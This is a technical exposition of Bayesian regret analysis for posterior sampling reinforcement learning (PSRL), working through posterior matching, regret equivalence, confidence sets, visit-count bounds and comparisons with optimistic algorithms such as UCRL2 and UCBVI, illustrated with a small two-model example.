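The rule for breaking ties matters. Suppose we add a third model to the example, in which left and right both lead to G with probability 0.5, and give each model probability 1/3. Left is optimal in models 1 and 3, and right is optimal in models 2 and 3. Each is therefore optimal with probability 2/3, and no agent can choose both actions with these probabilities, because they add up to 4/3. If ties go to left, the designated optimum is left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and PSRL matches these probabilities if it breaks ties the same way. Goo and Hong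 fix an order on the actions and always take the earliest optimal one. Optimal values match without such a rule, because all optimal policies of a model have the same value in that model.

The sampled policy has the same conditional distribution as the optimal policy, which is a stronger property than choosing each action with the correct probability. In the corridor with a reward at one of its two ends, an agent that draws a new model at every step chooses each direction with the correct probability, but its sequence of moves is almost never one that could be optimal.

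### The start-state condition

So far, every model has had the same distribution $\rho$ of starting states. Goo and Hong show that the agent need not know $\rho$, as long as $\rho$ does not depend on the true model. The agent then learns nothing about $M^*$ from seeing the starting state, so matching still holds afterward.

If the distribution does depend on the model, write $\rho_m$ for the distribution in model $m$ and $V^*_1(s; m)$ for the optimal value from state $s$ in that model. The average $\sum_s \rho_m(s)\, V^*_1(s; m)$ is a function of one model, so matching applies to it:

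$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \rho_{M^*}(s)\, V^*_1(s; M^*) \,\Big|\, F_k\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \rho_{M_k}(s)\, V^*_1(s; M_k) \,\Big|\, F_k\Big].$$

The mixed average $\sum_s \rho_{M^*}(s)\, V^*_1(s; M_k)$ takes its starting states from the true model and its values from the drawn one. Because it depends on two models, its mean generally differs from that of an average that takes both starting states and values from the same model. The two are easy to confuse because the agent starts from states that the true model generates but plans with the drawn model.

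Suppose every episode begins in the usual start state in model 1, but four out of five episodes in model 2 begin in a dead end where the agent can earn nothing. The optimal value, averaged over each model's own starting states, is 0.9 in model 1 and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ in model 2. The two models are equally likely, so this value has mean 0.5 for both the true and the drawn model. The mixed version averages the drawn model's optimal value over the true model's starting states. The true model starts an episode in the usual state with probability 0.6 on average, the drawn model's optimal value from that state averages 0.7, and the two are independent, so the mean is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$.

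The missing 0.08 arises because the agent draws its model without using the evidence in the starting state. When an episode begins in the usual start state, the probability of model 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/6, but an agent that drew its model beforehand still has model 1 only half the time. Goo and Hong fix this by updating on the starting state before drawing $M_k$. The history then includes the starting state, and the optimal value from that state has the same mean under the true and the sampled model, about 0.833 when the episode begins in the usual start state.

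## Replacing the unknown optimal value and summing over episodes

Posterior matching removes the unknown optimal value from PSRL's average regret. Osband and colleagues point out that with many other learning algorithms, it is hard to connect the unknown optimal policy to the data the agent collects.

### The decomposition

Take the definition of episode regret and add and subtract $V^*(M_k)$, the optimal value of the drawn model:

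$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_k &= V^*(M^*) - V(\pi_k, M^*) \\
&= \big[V^*(M^*) - V^*(M_k)\big] + \big[V^*(M_k) - V(\pi_k, M^*)\big] \\
&= \big[V^*(M^*) - V^*(M_k)\big] + \big[V(\pi_k, M_k) - V(\pi_k, M^*)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because $\pi_k$ is optimal in $M_k$. The second bracket in that line is the model gap $D_k$, the value of $\pi_k$ in the drawn model $M_k$ minus its value in the true MDP.

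So far this is only algebra, true in every run. Now average over what remains uncertain given the history $F_k$. The optimal value is a bounded function of the model, so posterior matching gives $\mathbb{E}[V^*(M^*) - V^*(M_k) \mid F_k] = 0$. Only the model gap is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid F_k] = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid F_k].$$

By the tower property, averaging both sides over all histories gives $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}[D_k]$. Summing over the $K$ episodes gives

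$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[D_k].$$

Osband and colleagues named this result regret equivalence. It is an equality that holds for every prior and does not depend on the number of states or actions. It also applies beyond finite problems. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) uses it to begin bounding regret when the state space is unbounded.

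The identity still holds approximately when the agent samples or plans inexactly. An inexact sampler changes the episode's mean regret by the error it causes in the mean optimal value. If the agent's policy falls short of the drawn model's optimal value by at most $\eta$, that adds at most $\eta$ more. These errors add up over episodes, so an error that never shrinks can add regret in proportion to $K$.

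### The example, case by case

In the first episode of the two-model example, the four combinations of true and drawn model are equally likely:

| True model | Drawn model | Action | $V^*(M^*) - V^*(M_1)$ | Model gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Right | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | Left | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

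Regret and model gap have the same average, although they differ whenever the agent draws the wrong model. If model 1 is true and the agent draws model 2, it goes right and gets the 0.5 it predicted, so the model gap is zero while the regret is 0.4. In the reverse case, the agent predicts 0.9 for left and gets 0.2 on average. The gap of 0.7 then exceeds the regret of 0.3 by 0.4, which offsets the difference in the first case.

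This cancellation holds in general. Given the history, $M^*$ and $M_k$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the difference in optimal values.

Unlike regret, the model gap can be negative. Suppose there were a third model in which left leads to G with probability 0.6. If model 1 is true and the agent draws the third model, it goes left and has no regret. But the policy's value is 0.6 under the third model and 0.9 under model 1, so the model gap is −0.3.

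When the posterior probability of model 1 is $p$, the mean model gap and the mean regret are both $0.7\,p(1-p)$, so they are equal after every history. By the tower property, their averages over the three possible histories of the first episode are also equal, and both are about 0.132 in the second episode.

We can check this by counting runs without using the posterior matching identity. Model 2 is true in 500 of 1,000 runs. In 250 of these the agent goes right first, learns nothing, and draws model 1 for the second episode in 125. In the other 250 it goes left first. About 50 of those runs lead to G, and the agent then draws model 1 in about 41. About 200 lead to B, and it then draws model 1 in about 22. So in roughly 188 runs the agent goes left in the second episode when it should go right. The model gap is 0.7 in each, which totals about 132 over the 1,000 runs. The same count for model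 1 gives another 188 runs with a wrong draw. The regret is 0.4 per run in one group of 188 and 0.3 in the other, which also totals about 132.

### Why the model gap is easier to handle

The model gap concerns only $\pi_k$, the policy the agent follows, so it can be large only if the drawn and true models disagree about rewards or transitions that this policy encounters. The agent is about to observe those rewards and transitions. In the example, the agent incurs a model gap only by going left in model 2, and four times out of five it then lands in B, which divides the odds on model 1 by 8. A positive gap therefore tends to produce the evidence that shrinks later gaps. Regret need not produce such evidence, since the agent loses 0.4 and learns nothing when it goes right in model 1.

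A small model gap does not guarantee low regret, though. The greedy agent, which acts on the average model, predicts 0.55 for left in the first episode. That is also the mean true value of left, so its model gap is zero on average. The same is true in every later episode of this example, yet the greedy agent's regret grows in proportion to $K$. Its regret comes entirely from the other bracket of the decomposition, because the true optimal value averages 0.7 and the agent's prediction for the best policy is only 0.55.

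The decomposition thus works for an agent whose predicted value is, on average, at least as high as the true optimal value. PSRL's predicted value equals the optimal value on average, and optimistic algorithms are designed to predict a value at least that high.

### Optimism and stochastic optimism

An optimistic agent builds a confidence set before each episode, then picks the model in the set and the policy that together give the highest value. The standard proof for such algorithms, as Osband and Van Roy describe it, uses the same two brackets, with the optimistic model in the role of $M_k$. Whichever model is true, the confidence set contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the optimistic value is at least $V^*(M^*)$, so the first bracket is at most zero. The proof then bounds the second bracket.

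Suppose the optimistic agent's confidence set in the first episode contains both models. It acts on model 1, predicts 0.9 and goes left. The averages for the three agents are:

| Agent | Predicted value of its policy | Optimal value minus predicted value | Model gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| PSRL | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Optimistic | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

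The greedy and optimistic agents make the same choice and have the same regret, but the model gap bounds the regret only for the optimistic agent. For that agent, the gap exceeds the regret by 0.2 because the predicted value is higher than the optimal value. For PSRL, the model gap equals the regret on average.

*Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) uses a single proof to analyse a posterior sampling algorithm and two optimistic ones, which shows how close the two arguments are. In the problem it studies, the agent faces several independent Markov chains and moves one at a time. On a likely event, the first bracket has mean zero for posterior sampling and at most zero for the optimistic algorithms. Past observations determine whether this event holds, so when the proof restricts to it, the true and sampled problems still have the same distribution given those observations.

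Osband and Van Roy express the similarity through a property they call stochastic optimism. A random quantity $X$ is stochastically optimistic for $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

for every function $u$ that is increasing and convex, meaning that it curves upward or is straight. The choice $u(x) = x$ requires $X$ to have at least as high a mean as $Y$. Functions that curve upward give extra weight to high values, so $X$ must also have at least as much chance of being very large, in an averaged sense. Roughly, $X$ is higher than $Y$, more spread out, or both.

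Given any history, PSRL's predicted value $V^*(M_k)$ is stochastically optimistic for $V^*(M^*)$ because the two have the same distribution, so the defining inequality is an equality for every $u$. In the first episode, each is 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. A constant prediction of 0.7 would have the right mean but would not be stochastically optimistic, because for $u(x) = \max(x - 0.7, 0)$ the average of $u$ is 0 for the constant prediction and 0.1 for the true optimal value. The regret identity requires only equal means. Osband and Van Roy use the stronger property elsewhere, to compare the random error in sampled transition probabilities with a Gaussian variable.

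They also draw a general conclusion from the parallel. Suppose an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most $f(S,A,H,T,\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every model, and the proof follows the standard pattern. Then, for every prior,

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(\text{PSRL}) \le 2 f(S,A,H,T,1/T) + 2.$$

Osband and Van Roy sketch the proof. The difference in optimal values drops out, and by matching, the drawn model is as likely as the true one to lie in the optimistic algorithm's confidence set. The proof then compares each of these models with the optimistic one. Each comparison contributes at most $f$, which gives the factor of two. The true and the drawn model each fall outside the confidence sets with probability at most $1/T$, and total regret is at most $T$, so these failures add at most 2.

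The theorem covers UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm that Osband and colleagues compared with PSRL in 2013. It would even cover optimistic algorithms that are undiscovered or too slow to run. But it compares PSRL's average regret with the bound on the optimistic algorithm's regret, not with the regret itself, so an optimistic algorithm that does much better than its bound could still beat PSRL by more than a factor of two.

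### One model, one run

The identity holds on average over the prior but fails for a fixed model. In the first episode, PSRL's mean regret is 0.2 and its mean model gap is 0 if model 1 is true. If model 2 is true, they are 0.15 and 0.35. In 2013, a reviewer of the paper by Osband and colleagues noted that averaging over the prior makes the matching lemma possible.

A version for single runs is tempting. The theorem in which Osband and colleagues state the identity also refers to a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Write $X_k = \Delta_k - D_k = V^*(M^*) - V^*(M_k)$. Their proof notes that $X_k$ lies between $-H$ and $H$ and has mean zero given the history. For many sums, these two facts lead to the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of random quantities that average zero given the past. Here it would give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

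$$\sum_{k=1}^K \Delta_k \le \sum_{k=1}^K D_k + H\sqrt{2K\log(1/\delta)}.$$

However, the inequality also requires each $X_k$ to be determined by the history up to the end of its episode. This fails here because $X_k$ contains the unknown $V^*(M^*)$, which is the same in every episode. If the true optimal value is higher than the agent expects, the $X_k$ tend to be positive, and the errors do not cancel.

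The bound can fail in the two-model example with a prior probability of 1/1000 on model 1. Take $K = 1000$. With probability about 1/2700, model 1 is true and the agent never draws it. The agent then goes right in every episode, with a regret of 0.4 and a model gap of 0 each time, so total regret exceeds the total model gap by 400. With $H = 2$ and $\delta = 1/3000$, the formula above implies that the excess is greater than about 253 with probability at most 1/3000, which is less than 1/2700.

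It helps to split $X_k$ in two. Let $v_k = \mathbb{E}[V^*(M^*) \mid F_k]$ be the agent's estimate of the optimal value. Then

$$X_k = \big[V^*(M^*) - v_k\big] + \big[v_k - V^*(M_k)\big].$$

The second bracket comes from the random draw of $M_k$. Once the agent has drawn $M_k$, the history determines this bracket, so Azuma–Hoeffding applies, and with high probability its sum is at most of order $H\sqrt K$. The first bracket is the agent's error about the optimal value, which persists until the agent learns enough to correct it. In the unlucky runs above, this error is about 0.4 in every episode.

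For a single run we can still use Markov's inequality, because regret is never negative. If Bayesian regret is at most $B$, total regret exceeds $B/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$ under the prior. This bound is much weaker than the failed one, since it grows like $1/\delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, but it does not require the differences to cancel.

### Inserting a bound that the agent never uses

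The drawn model's value is not the only quantity we can add and subtract. Russo and Van Roy proved a more general decomposition for problems with one decision per round. It carries over to MDPs if we treat each policy as one action and its value as that action's mean reward. Let $U_k$ be any function that assigns a number to each policy and that the history fixes, and write $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy of $M^*$. Then

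$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^*, M^*) - U_k(\pi^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[U_k(\pi_k) - V(\pi_k, M^*)\big].$$

By probability matching, $U_k(\pi_k)$ and $U_k(\pi^*)$ have the same mean, so we have added and subtracted the same number on average.

Three choices of $U_1$ for the first episode of the example show the effect:

| $U_1$(left) | $U_1$(right) | Optimal value minus $U_1$ at the optimal policy | $U_1$ minus true value at PSRL's policy | Sum |
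|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.525 | 0.175 |

The choice of $U_k$ doesn't affect what the agent does, so the sum stays the same, but some choices make the terms much easier to bound. If $U_k$ is an upper confidence bound, as in the first row, then $V(\pi^*, M^*)$ rarely exceeds $U_k(\pi^*)$, so the first term is small or negative. The remaining term is the amount by which $U_k$ overestimates the value of the policy the agent follows, which tends to shrink as the agent gathers data about that policy.

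An optimistic agent that maximises $U_k$ satisfies a similar inequality, but its policy, and therefore its performance, depends on the choice of $U_k$. A loose bound makes it explore too much, and with the posterior means in the second row it would become the greedy agent. Russo and Van Roy emphasise that their regret bound for PSRL holds for all upper confidence bounds at once, so PSRL benefits from the best one, even if no analyst has found it or it would take too much computation. They think posterior sampling clearly outperformed recent optimistic algorithms in their simulations probably because good confidence bounds are hard to design.

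For a problem with $n$ actions and $T$ rounds, Russo and Van Roy choose $U_k$ to be each action's average observed reward plus a margin that shrinks as the action is tried more often. This gives a Bayesian regret bound of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$ for any prior, even one under which the actions are related. The bound is useless when applied directly to MDPs, because each policy counts as an action and $n$ becomes the number of policies, $A^{SH}$. The margins are computed separately for each policy, although two policies that take the same action in the same state generate data about the same transitions. A useful bound for MDPs has to count visits to state-action pairs, of which there are only $SA$.

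## The first regret bound: from model gaps to visit counts

Osband and colleagues proved such a bound in 2013. For every prior over models with rewards between 0 and 1, and some numerical constant $c$,

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le c\,HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}.$$

The proof starts from the model gap $D_k$, which has the same mean as the regret of episode $k$. It splits the gap into single-step errors, bounds each error using the number of times the agent has tried that step's action in that step's state, and adds up the bounds.

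### Errors about single steps

Fix an episode, the true model $M^*$ and the drawn model $M_k$. Write $r$ and $P$ for the true mean rewards and transition probabilities, and $\tilde r$ and $\tilde P$ for those of the drawn model. Let $V_h(s)$ be the average reward that $\pi_k$ earns in the true MDP from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the episode, and let $\tilde V_h(s)$ be the same quantity in the drawn model. Both satisfy the Bellman recursion for a fixed policy, so with $a = \pi_k(s,h)$,

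$$\tilde V_h(s) - V_h(s) = \tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\tilde V_{h+1}(s') - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V_{h+1}(s').$$

The two sums differ in both the probabilities and the values. To separate these differences, add and subtract $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\tilde V_{h+1}(s')$. This gives

$$\tilde V_h(s) - V_h(s) = e_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[\tilde V_{h+1}(s') - V_{h+1}(s')\big],$$

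where the one-step error is

$$e_h(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\tilde V_{h+1}(s').$$

What remains is the same difference one step later, averaged over where the true process goes. We can expand it in the same way, and so on until the episode ends and both values are zero. Therefore

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h(s_h,a_h) \,\Big|\, F_k, M^*, M_k\Big],$$

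where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the states and actions that occur when the agent follows $\pi_k$ in the true MDP.

The 2013 paper has the wrong sign on the difference in next-step values, although its final formula is correct. Goo and Hong give the expansion with the right sign, as do Belomestny and colleagues, who call it the simulation lemma.

We can check the sign in a variant of the two-model example in which the agent is also unsure of the reward in G. Suppose that in the drawn model, left leads to G with probability 0.9 and the mean reward in G is 1, while the true probability is 0.2 and the true mean reward is 0.6. The value of left is 0.9 in the drawn model and 0.12 in the true model, so the model gap is 0.78. The error at step 1 is $(0.9 - 0.2) \times 1 = 0.7$. The error at step 2 is 0.4 in G, which the agent reaches with probability 0.2, so it adds 0.08. The total is 0.78, which equals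 the model gap. If the sign of the step 2 error were reversed, the total would be 0.62.

We could also have added and subtracted $\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a) V_{h+1}(s')$. The errors would then be $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ at step 1 and $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ at step 2, which also add up to 0.78. But this version averages over imagined episodes, in which the agent reaches G nine times out of ten. The agent collects data only in real episodes, so for the proof we need the version that averages over those.

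### A confidence set that covers both models

Let $N_k(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ before episode $k$. Let $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ be the observed transition frequencies and average rewards. The confidence set $C_k$ contains every model $M$ that satisfies, for all state-action pairs,

$$\|P_M(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \le \beta_k(s,a), \qquad |\bar r_M(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \le \tfrac12 \beta_k(s,a),$$

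$$\beta_k(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2SAK t_k)}{\max\{1, N_k(s,a)\}}}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the number of the first step of episode $k$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, which is at most 2. Osband and colleagues adapted these sets from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), who introduced the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. (Osband and colleagues allow the rewards the full radius $\beta_k$, but half is enough.)

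To see that $C_k$ almost always contains the true model, consider one state-action pair after $n$ visits. The distance $\|\hat P - P\|_1$ is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of next states exceeds the true probability of that group. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality says that the excess is at least $x$ with probability at most $e^{-2nx^2}$. There are $2^S$ groups, so

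$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P - P\|_1 \ge \beta\big) \le 2^S e^{-n\beta^2/2}.$$

With the radius above, the right-hand side is $2^S(2SAKt_k)^{-7S}$. If we sum this over all $SA$ pairs and all possible values of $n$ and add the much easier bound for the rewards, the total is still far below $1/K$.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed number of independent observations, but the count $N_k$ is random because the agent chooses actions based on what it has seen. Goo and Hong handle this by imagining a stack of outcomes for each state-action pair, drawn in advance. Each visit reveals the next outcome. The agent's choices affect which stack it uses next but not what the stacks contain, so the inequality applies to the first $n$ outcomes for every $n$. Making the bound hold for all $n$ at once only makes the logarithm larger.

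This argument holds in every fixed MDP, and so also on average over the prior, but it covers only the true model. For the drawn model we need posterior matching again. The history determines $C_k$, so given the history the drawn model is as likely as the true one to lie outside $C_k$, and on average both probabilities are at most $1/K$. An agent that kept drawing from the prior would lack this guarantee, because it would keep drawing models that its data had ruled out.

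The model gap is at most $H$, so the episodes in which either model lies outside $C_k$ add at most $K \cdot H \cdot 2/K = 2H$ to the Bayesian regret.

When both models lie in $C_k$, they are close to the same frequencies and therefore to each other. Their mean rewards differ by at most $\beta_k$, and their transition probabilities by at most $2\beta_k$ in total. The transition part of the one-step error is

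$$\sum_{s'} \big[\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\tilde V_{h+1}(s').$$

The values $\tilde V_{h+1}(s')$ lie between 0 and $H-h$. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, subtracting the same number from every value leaves the sum unchanged. We can therefore shift the values to lie between $-(H-h)/2$ and $(H-h)/2$, so the sum is at most $(H-h)\beta_k$. Without the shift, the bound would be twice as large. Adding the reward part, and using the fact that the whole one-step error can never exceed $H-h+1$, we get

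$$|e_h(s,a)| \le (H-h+1)\min\{\beta_k(s,a),1\} \le H\min\{\beta_k(s,a),1\}.$$

Summing over steps and episodes gives

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le 2H + H\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\min\{\beta_k(s_h,a_h),1\}\Big].$$

### Counting visits

The double sum can grow quickly only while the agent keeps visiting state-action pairs that it has rarely visited. This cannot last, because every visit raises one of only $SA$ counts.

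The count $N_k$ stays fixed during an episode, although the agent may visit the same pair up to $H$ times in it. So we separately bound the visits to each pair in episodes that begin with $N_k \le H$. Each pair has at most $2H$ such visits, with at most $H$ before the last such episode and at most $H$ during it. Over all pairs, there are at most $2HSA$ such visits, and each adds at most 1 to the double sum.

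In every other episode, $N_k > H$. If a visit is the $j$-th visit to its pair overall, then $j \le N_k + H \le 2N_k$, and so $1/\sqrt{N_k} \le \sqrt{2/j}$. For a pair with $n$ visits in total, these terms add up to at most

$$\sqrt2\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt j} \le 2\sqrt{2n}.$$

The numbers of visits to the $SA$ pairs add up to $T$. The sum of their square roots is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and it is then $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by the constant part of $\beta_k$ and by $H$, we get

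$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le 2H + 2H^2SA + HS\sqrt{112\,AT\log(2SAKT)}.$$

The last term has the order that the theorem claims. The term $2H^2SA$ comes from early visits. Regret never exceeds $T$, so this term matters only if it is smaller than $T$. In that case it is also smaller than $H\sqrt{2SAT}$, which is smaller than the last term.

The factor $H$ appears because an error in a transition probability can lose the agent all the reward it could still earn in the episode. The visit counts contribute $\sqrt{SAT}$ because the proof bounds the error at each state-action pair separately. The remaining $\sqrt S$ comes from bounding the distance between transition distributions, which requires controlling the error on all $2^S$ sets of next states. Together these factors give $HS\sqrt{AT}$. Since $S\sqrt{AT} = \sqrt{S^2AT}$ and an MDP has $S^2A$ transition probabilities, the bound grows as if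 the agent had to learn each probability separately.

That last $\sqrt S$ accounts for the worst possible value function. Goo and Hong compare this case with a value function that does not depend on the data. Suppose there are ten equally likely next states, 1,000 visits, and values between 0 and 20. If we choose the values in advance, the average error in the predicted next-step value is at most about 0.32. If we instead choose them to make the error as large as possible after seeing the frequencies, the average error is about 0.76. The ratio between the two grows like $\sqrt S$. The proof uses the worst-case error because the values in the one-step error come from the drawn model, which depends on the same data as the frequencies.

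### What the bound is worth in numbers

Osband and colleagues state the bound as $HS\sqrt{30AT\log(SAT)}$. Their constant is too small, mainly because when counting visits they use $\sqrt n$ for a sum that is close to $2\sqrt n$. They also shorten the logarithm.

Even with the printed constant, the bound is uninformative until $T$ is very large. With 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 20 steps, it exceeds $T$, the most that any agent could lose, until about $1.4 \times 10^8$ steps, or nearly 7 million episodes. With the constant 112 and the full logarithm, it exceeds $T$ until almost $10^9$ steps. The printed bound guarantees that the agent loses at most a tenth of the largest possible reward only after about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ steps.

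Much of the delay comes from the confidence sets. The radius $\beta_k$ falls below 1 only after $14S\log(2SAKt_k)$ visits to a pair, which is about 5,400 visits at $10^8$ steps. Until then, the proof assumes the maximum error at every visit to that pair, as if the agent had learned nothing about it.

The theorem also assumes nothing about the prior except that $M^*$ was drawn from it. In the two-model example, the agent has only one uncertain probability to learn, but the bound is the same as for a prior under which every reward and transition is unknown. With three states, two actions and two steps, the printed bound is about 6,400 after 1,000 episodes, although total regret cannot exceed 400 because each episode adds at most 0.4.

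So the bound is a poor forecast of PSRL's regret, but it does establish that regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for any prior, including priors that relate different states and actions to one another. Its dependence on the size of the problem is moderate, since it depends on $S$ and $A$ rather than on the number of policies, $A^{SH}$. Osband and colleagues also conclude that total regret divided by $T^\alpha$ tends to zero in probability for any $\alpha > 1/2$.

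Bounds for optimistic algorithms of the time were no more informative numerically. Jaksch and colleagues studied a setting without episodes, where the diameter $D$ takes the place of $H$. The diameter is the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. Their algorithm, UCRL2, has regret of at most $34DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in every MDP with diameter $D$. They also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. With $S = A = 10$, $D = 20$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $10^8$ steps, the upper bound is about $10^9$, ten times the largest possible loss, and the lower bound is about 6,700.

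Osband and Van Roy attribute part of the slack to sets that, like $C_k$, constrain each state and action separately and so allow the worst error everywhere at once. In their example, the agent has no real choice and moves at random to one of many states, each with its own reward. Suppose there are 100 such states and the agent has seen each one 100 times. Its estimate of each mean reward is typically off by up to 0.05. These errors are independent and mostly cancel, so the average over all 100 states is off by only about 0.005. But the set contains a model in which every state's mean reward exceeds its estimate by the full margin, and an optimistic agent would plan with that model. PSRL never computes $C_k$, so this looseness weakens the regret bound but doesn't affect the algorithm.

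### Borrowing the proofs of optimistic algorithms

Very little in this proof is specific to PSRL. Belomestny and colleagues use the same expansion, the same kind of confidence set and the same count of visits to prove a regret bound for an episodic version of UCRL, the predecessor of UCRL2. Their optimistic model takes the place of $M_k$ and lies in the confidence set because the algorithm picks it from there. For PSRL's drawn model, we need posterior matching instead.

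Osband and Van Roy's transfer theorem generalises this parallel. It bounds PSRL's Bayesian regret by about twice an optimistic algorithm's bound. The proof above avoids the factor of 2 because it compares the drawn model with the true one without going through an optimistic model.

The theorem applies only if the algorithm maximises value over a confidence set of MDPs and its regret proof follows the standard pattern. The last step of that pattern bounds the error of the optimistic model by concentration and a count of visits. This step must hold for every possible sequence of visits, because PSRL visits different states from the optimistic algorithm. The count above meets this requirement, since it works for any distribution of $T$ visits over $SA$ pairs. Osband and Van Roy list UCRL2, UCFH and MORMAX among the algorithms their theorem covers.

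The theorem does not show that PSRL matches every optimistic algorithm. Goo and Hong explain why it does not apply to UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017 whose worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithms. PSRL therefore does not inherit UCBVI's guarantee from the theorem.

UCBVI does not search a set of models. It plans with the observed frequencies $\hat P$ and adds a bonus to the reward of each action, which is larger for actions it has tried less often. In the simpler of two versions that Belomestny and colleagues describe, the bonus after $N$ visits is

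$$b = 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(SAHK/\delta)}{N}},$$

and the algorithm caps all values at $H$. The bonus only has to cover the error that $\hat P$ makes in predicting the true optimal value of the next state. The true optimal value function is fixed, whatever the data, so the bonus does not need the extra $\sqrt S$. The proof then works backwards from the last step to show that the algorithm's values are at least as high as the true optimal ones.

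These optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP in a confidence set. For instance, if episodes last 20 steps and the agent has tried an action once, the bonus alone is more than 20, so UCBVI gives that action a value of 20 even at the last step. In any model with rewards between 0 and 1, the action's value at that step is at most 1.

UCBVI's error bound does not apply to PSRL either, because its bonus covers the error for the true optimal values, while PSRL's one-step errors involve the drawn model's values $\tilde V_{h+1}$, which change with every draw. The transfer theorem requires a bound on the difference between models in a set, which the UCBVI proof does not provide. Goo and Hong therefore had to prove the corresponding rate for PSRL differently.

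## Sharper concentration proofs and the minimax rate

The extra $\sqrt S$ in the 2013 bound comes from the transition part of the one-step error. Call the transition probabilities for one state and action a row, and write $pv$ for the average $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$ of the values $v$ under the probabilities $p$. The transition part is then

$$e^P = (\tilde P - P)\,\tilde V,$$

where $P$ and $\tilde P$ are the true and drawn rows for the state and action the agent is in, and $\tilde V$ holds the drawn model's next-step values.

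If the values were fixed before any data came in, the number of states would not matter. But $\tilde P$ and $\tilde V$ come from the same sampled model and can depend on each other. The agent may return to the same state later in the episode, so a draw that makes that state's transition row more favorable also raises the values of the states that lead back to it. The prior can also link them directly. Suppose the action left leads to state X or Y, and the agent knows that the more likely state also gives more reward. Then every draw that makes X more likely than Y also makes X more valuable.

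A bound that holds for all value vectors at once avoids the problem, but it is looser. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) works out how much looser. For observed frequencies $\hat p$ and true probabilities $p$, the largest value of $(\hat p-p)v$ over all $v$ between 0 and $H$ is $\tfrac H2\|\hat p-p\|_1$. The worst vector puts $H$ on every state that the frequencies overstate and 0 on the rest. With $S$ equally likely next states and a large number $n$ of visits, this maximum averages about $H\sqrt{(S-1)/(2\pi n)}$. For 100 next states, 1,000 visits and $H=20$, that is about 2.5, compared with at most 0.32 for a vector fixed in advance. The maximum grows with $S$ in the same way when a Dirichlet draw replaces the observed frequencies.

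Agrawal and Jia analysed a modified, optimistic form of posterior sampling and relied on a lemma stating that $\|\hat p-p\|_1$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the number of states $S$. The lemma is false when $S$ is large. With 100 equally likely states, for example, the distance is typically about $7.9/\sqrt n$, but the lemma implies that it exceeds $2.5/\sqrt n$ at most one time in twenty. Zhang and Ji (2019) noticed the mistake in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* and concluded that the regret bound may not improve by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

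### The Gaussian comparison

Osband and Van Roy announced the first improvement for unmodified PSRL in 2017. They assume that the rows have independent Dirichlet priors, that the rewards have an independent prior with means between 0 and 1, and that the noise in the rewards is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For stage-independent models, in which rewards and transitions do not depend on the step, their bound is

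$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(K) \le 10H\sqrt{SAT\log(4SAT)}.$$

This bound is smaller than the 2013 bound by a factor of order $\sqrt S$. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, it falls below $T$ after about $4.6\times10^7$ steps, compared with $1.4\times10^8$ for the 2013 bound as printed.

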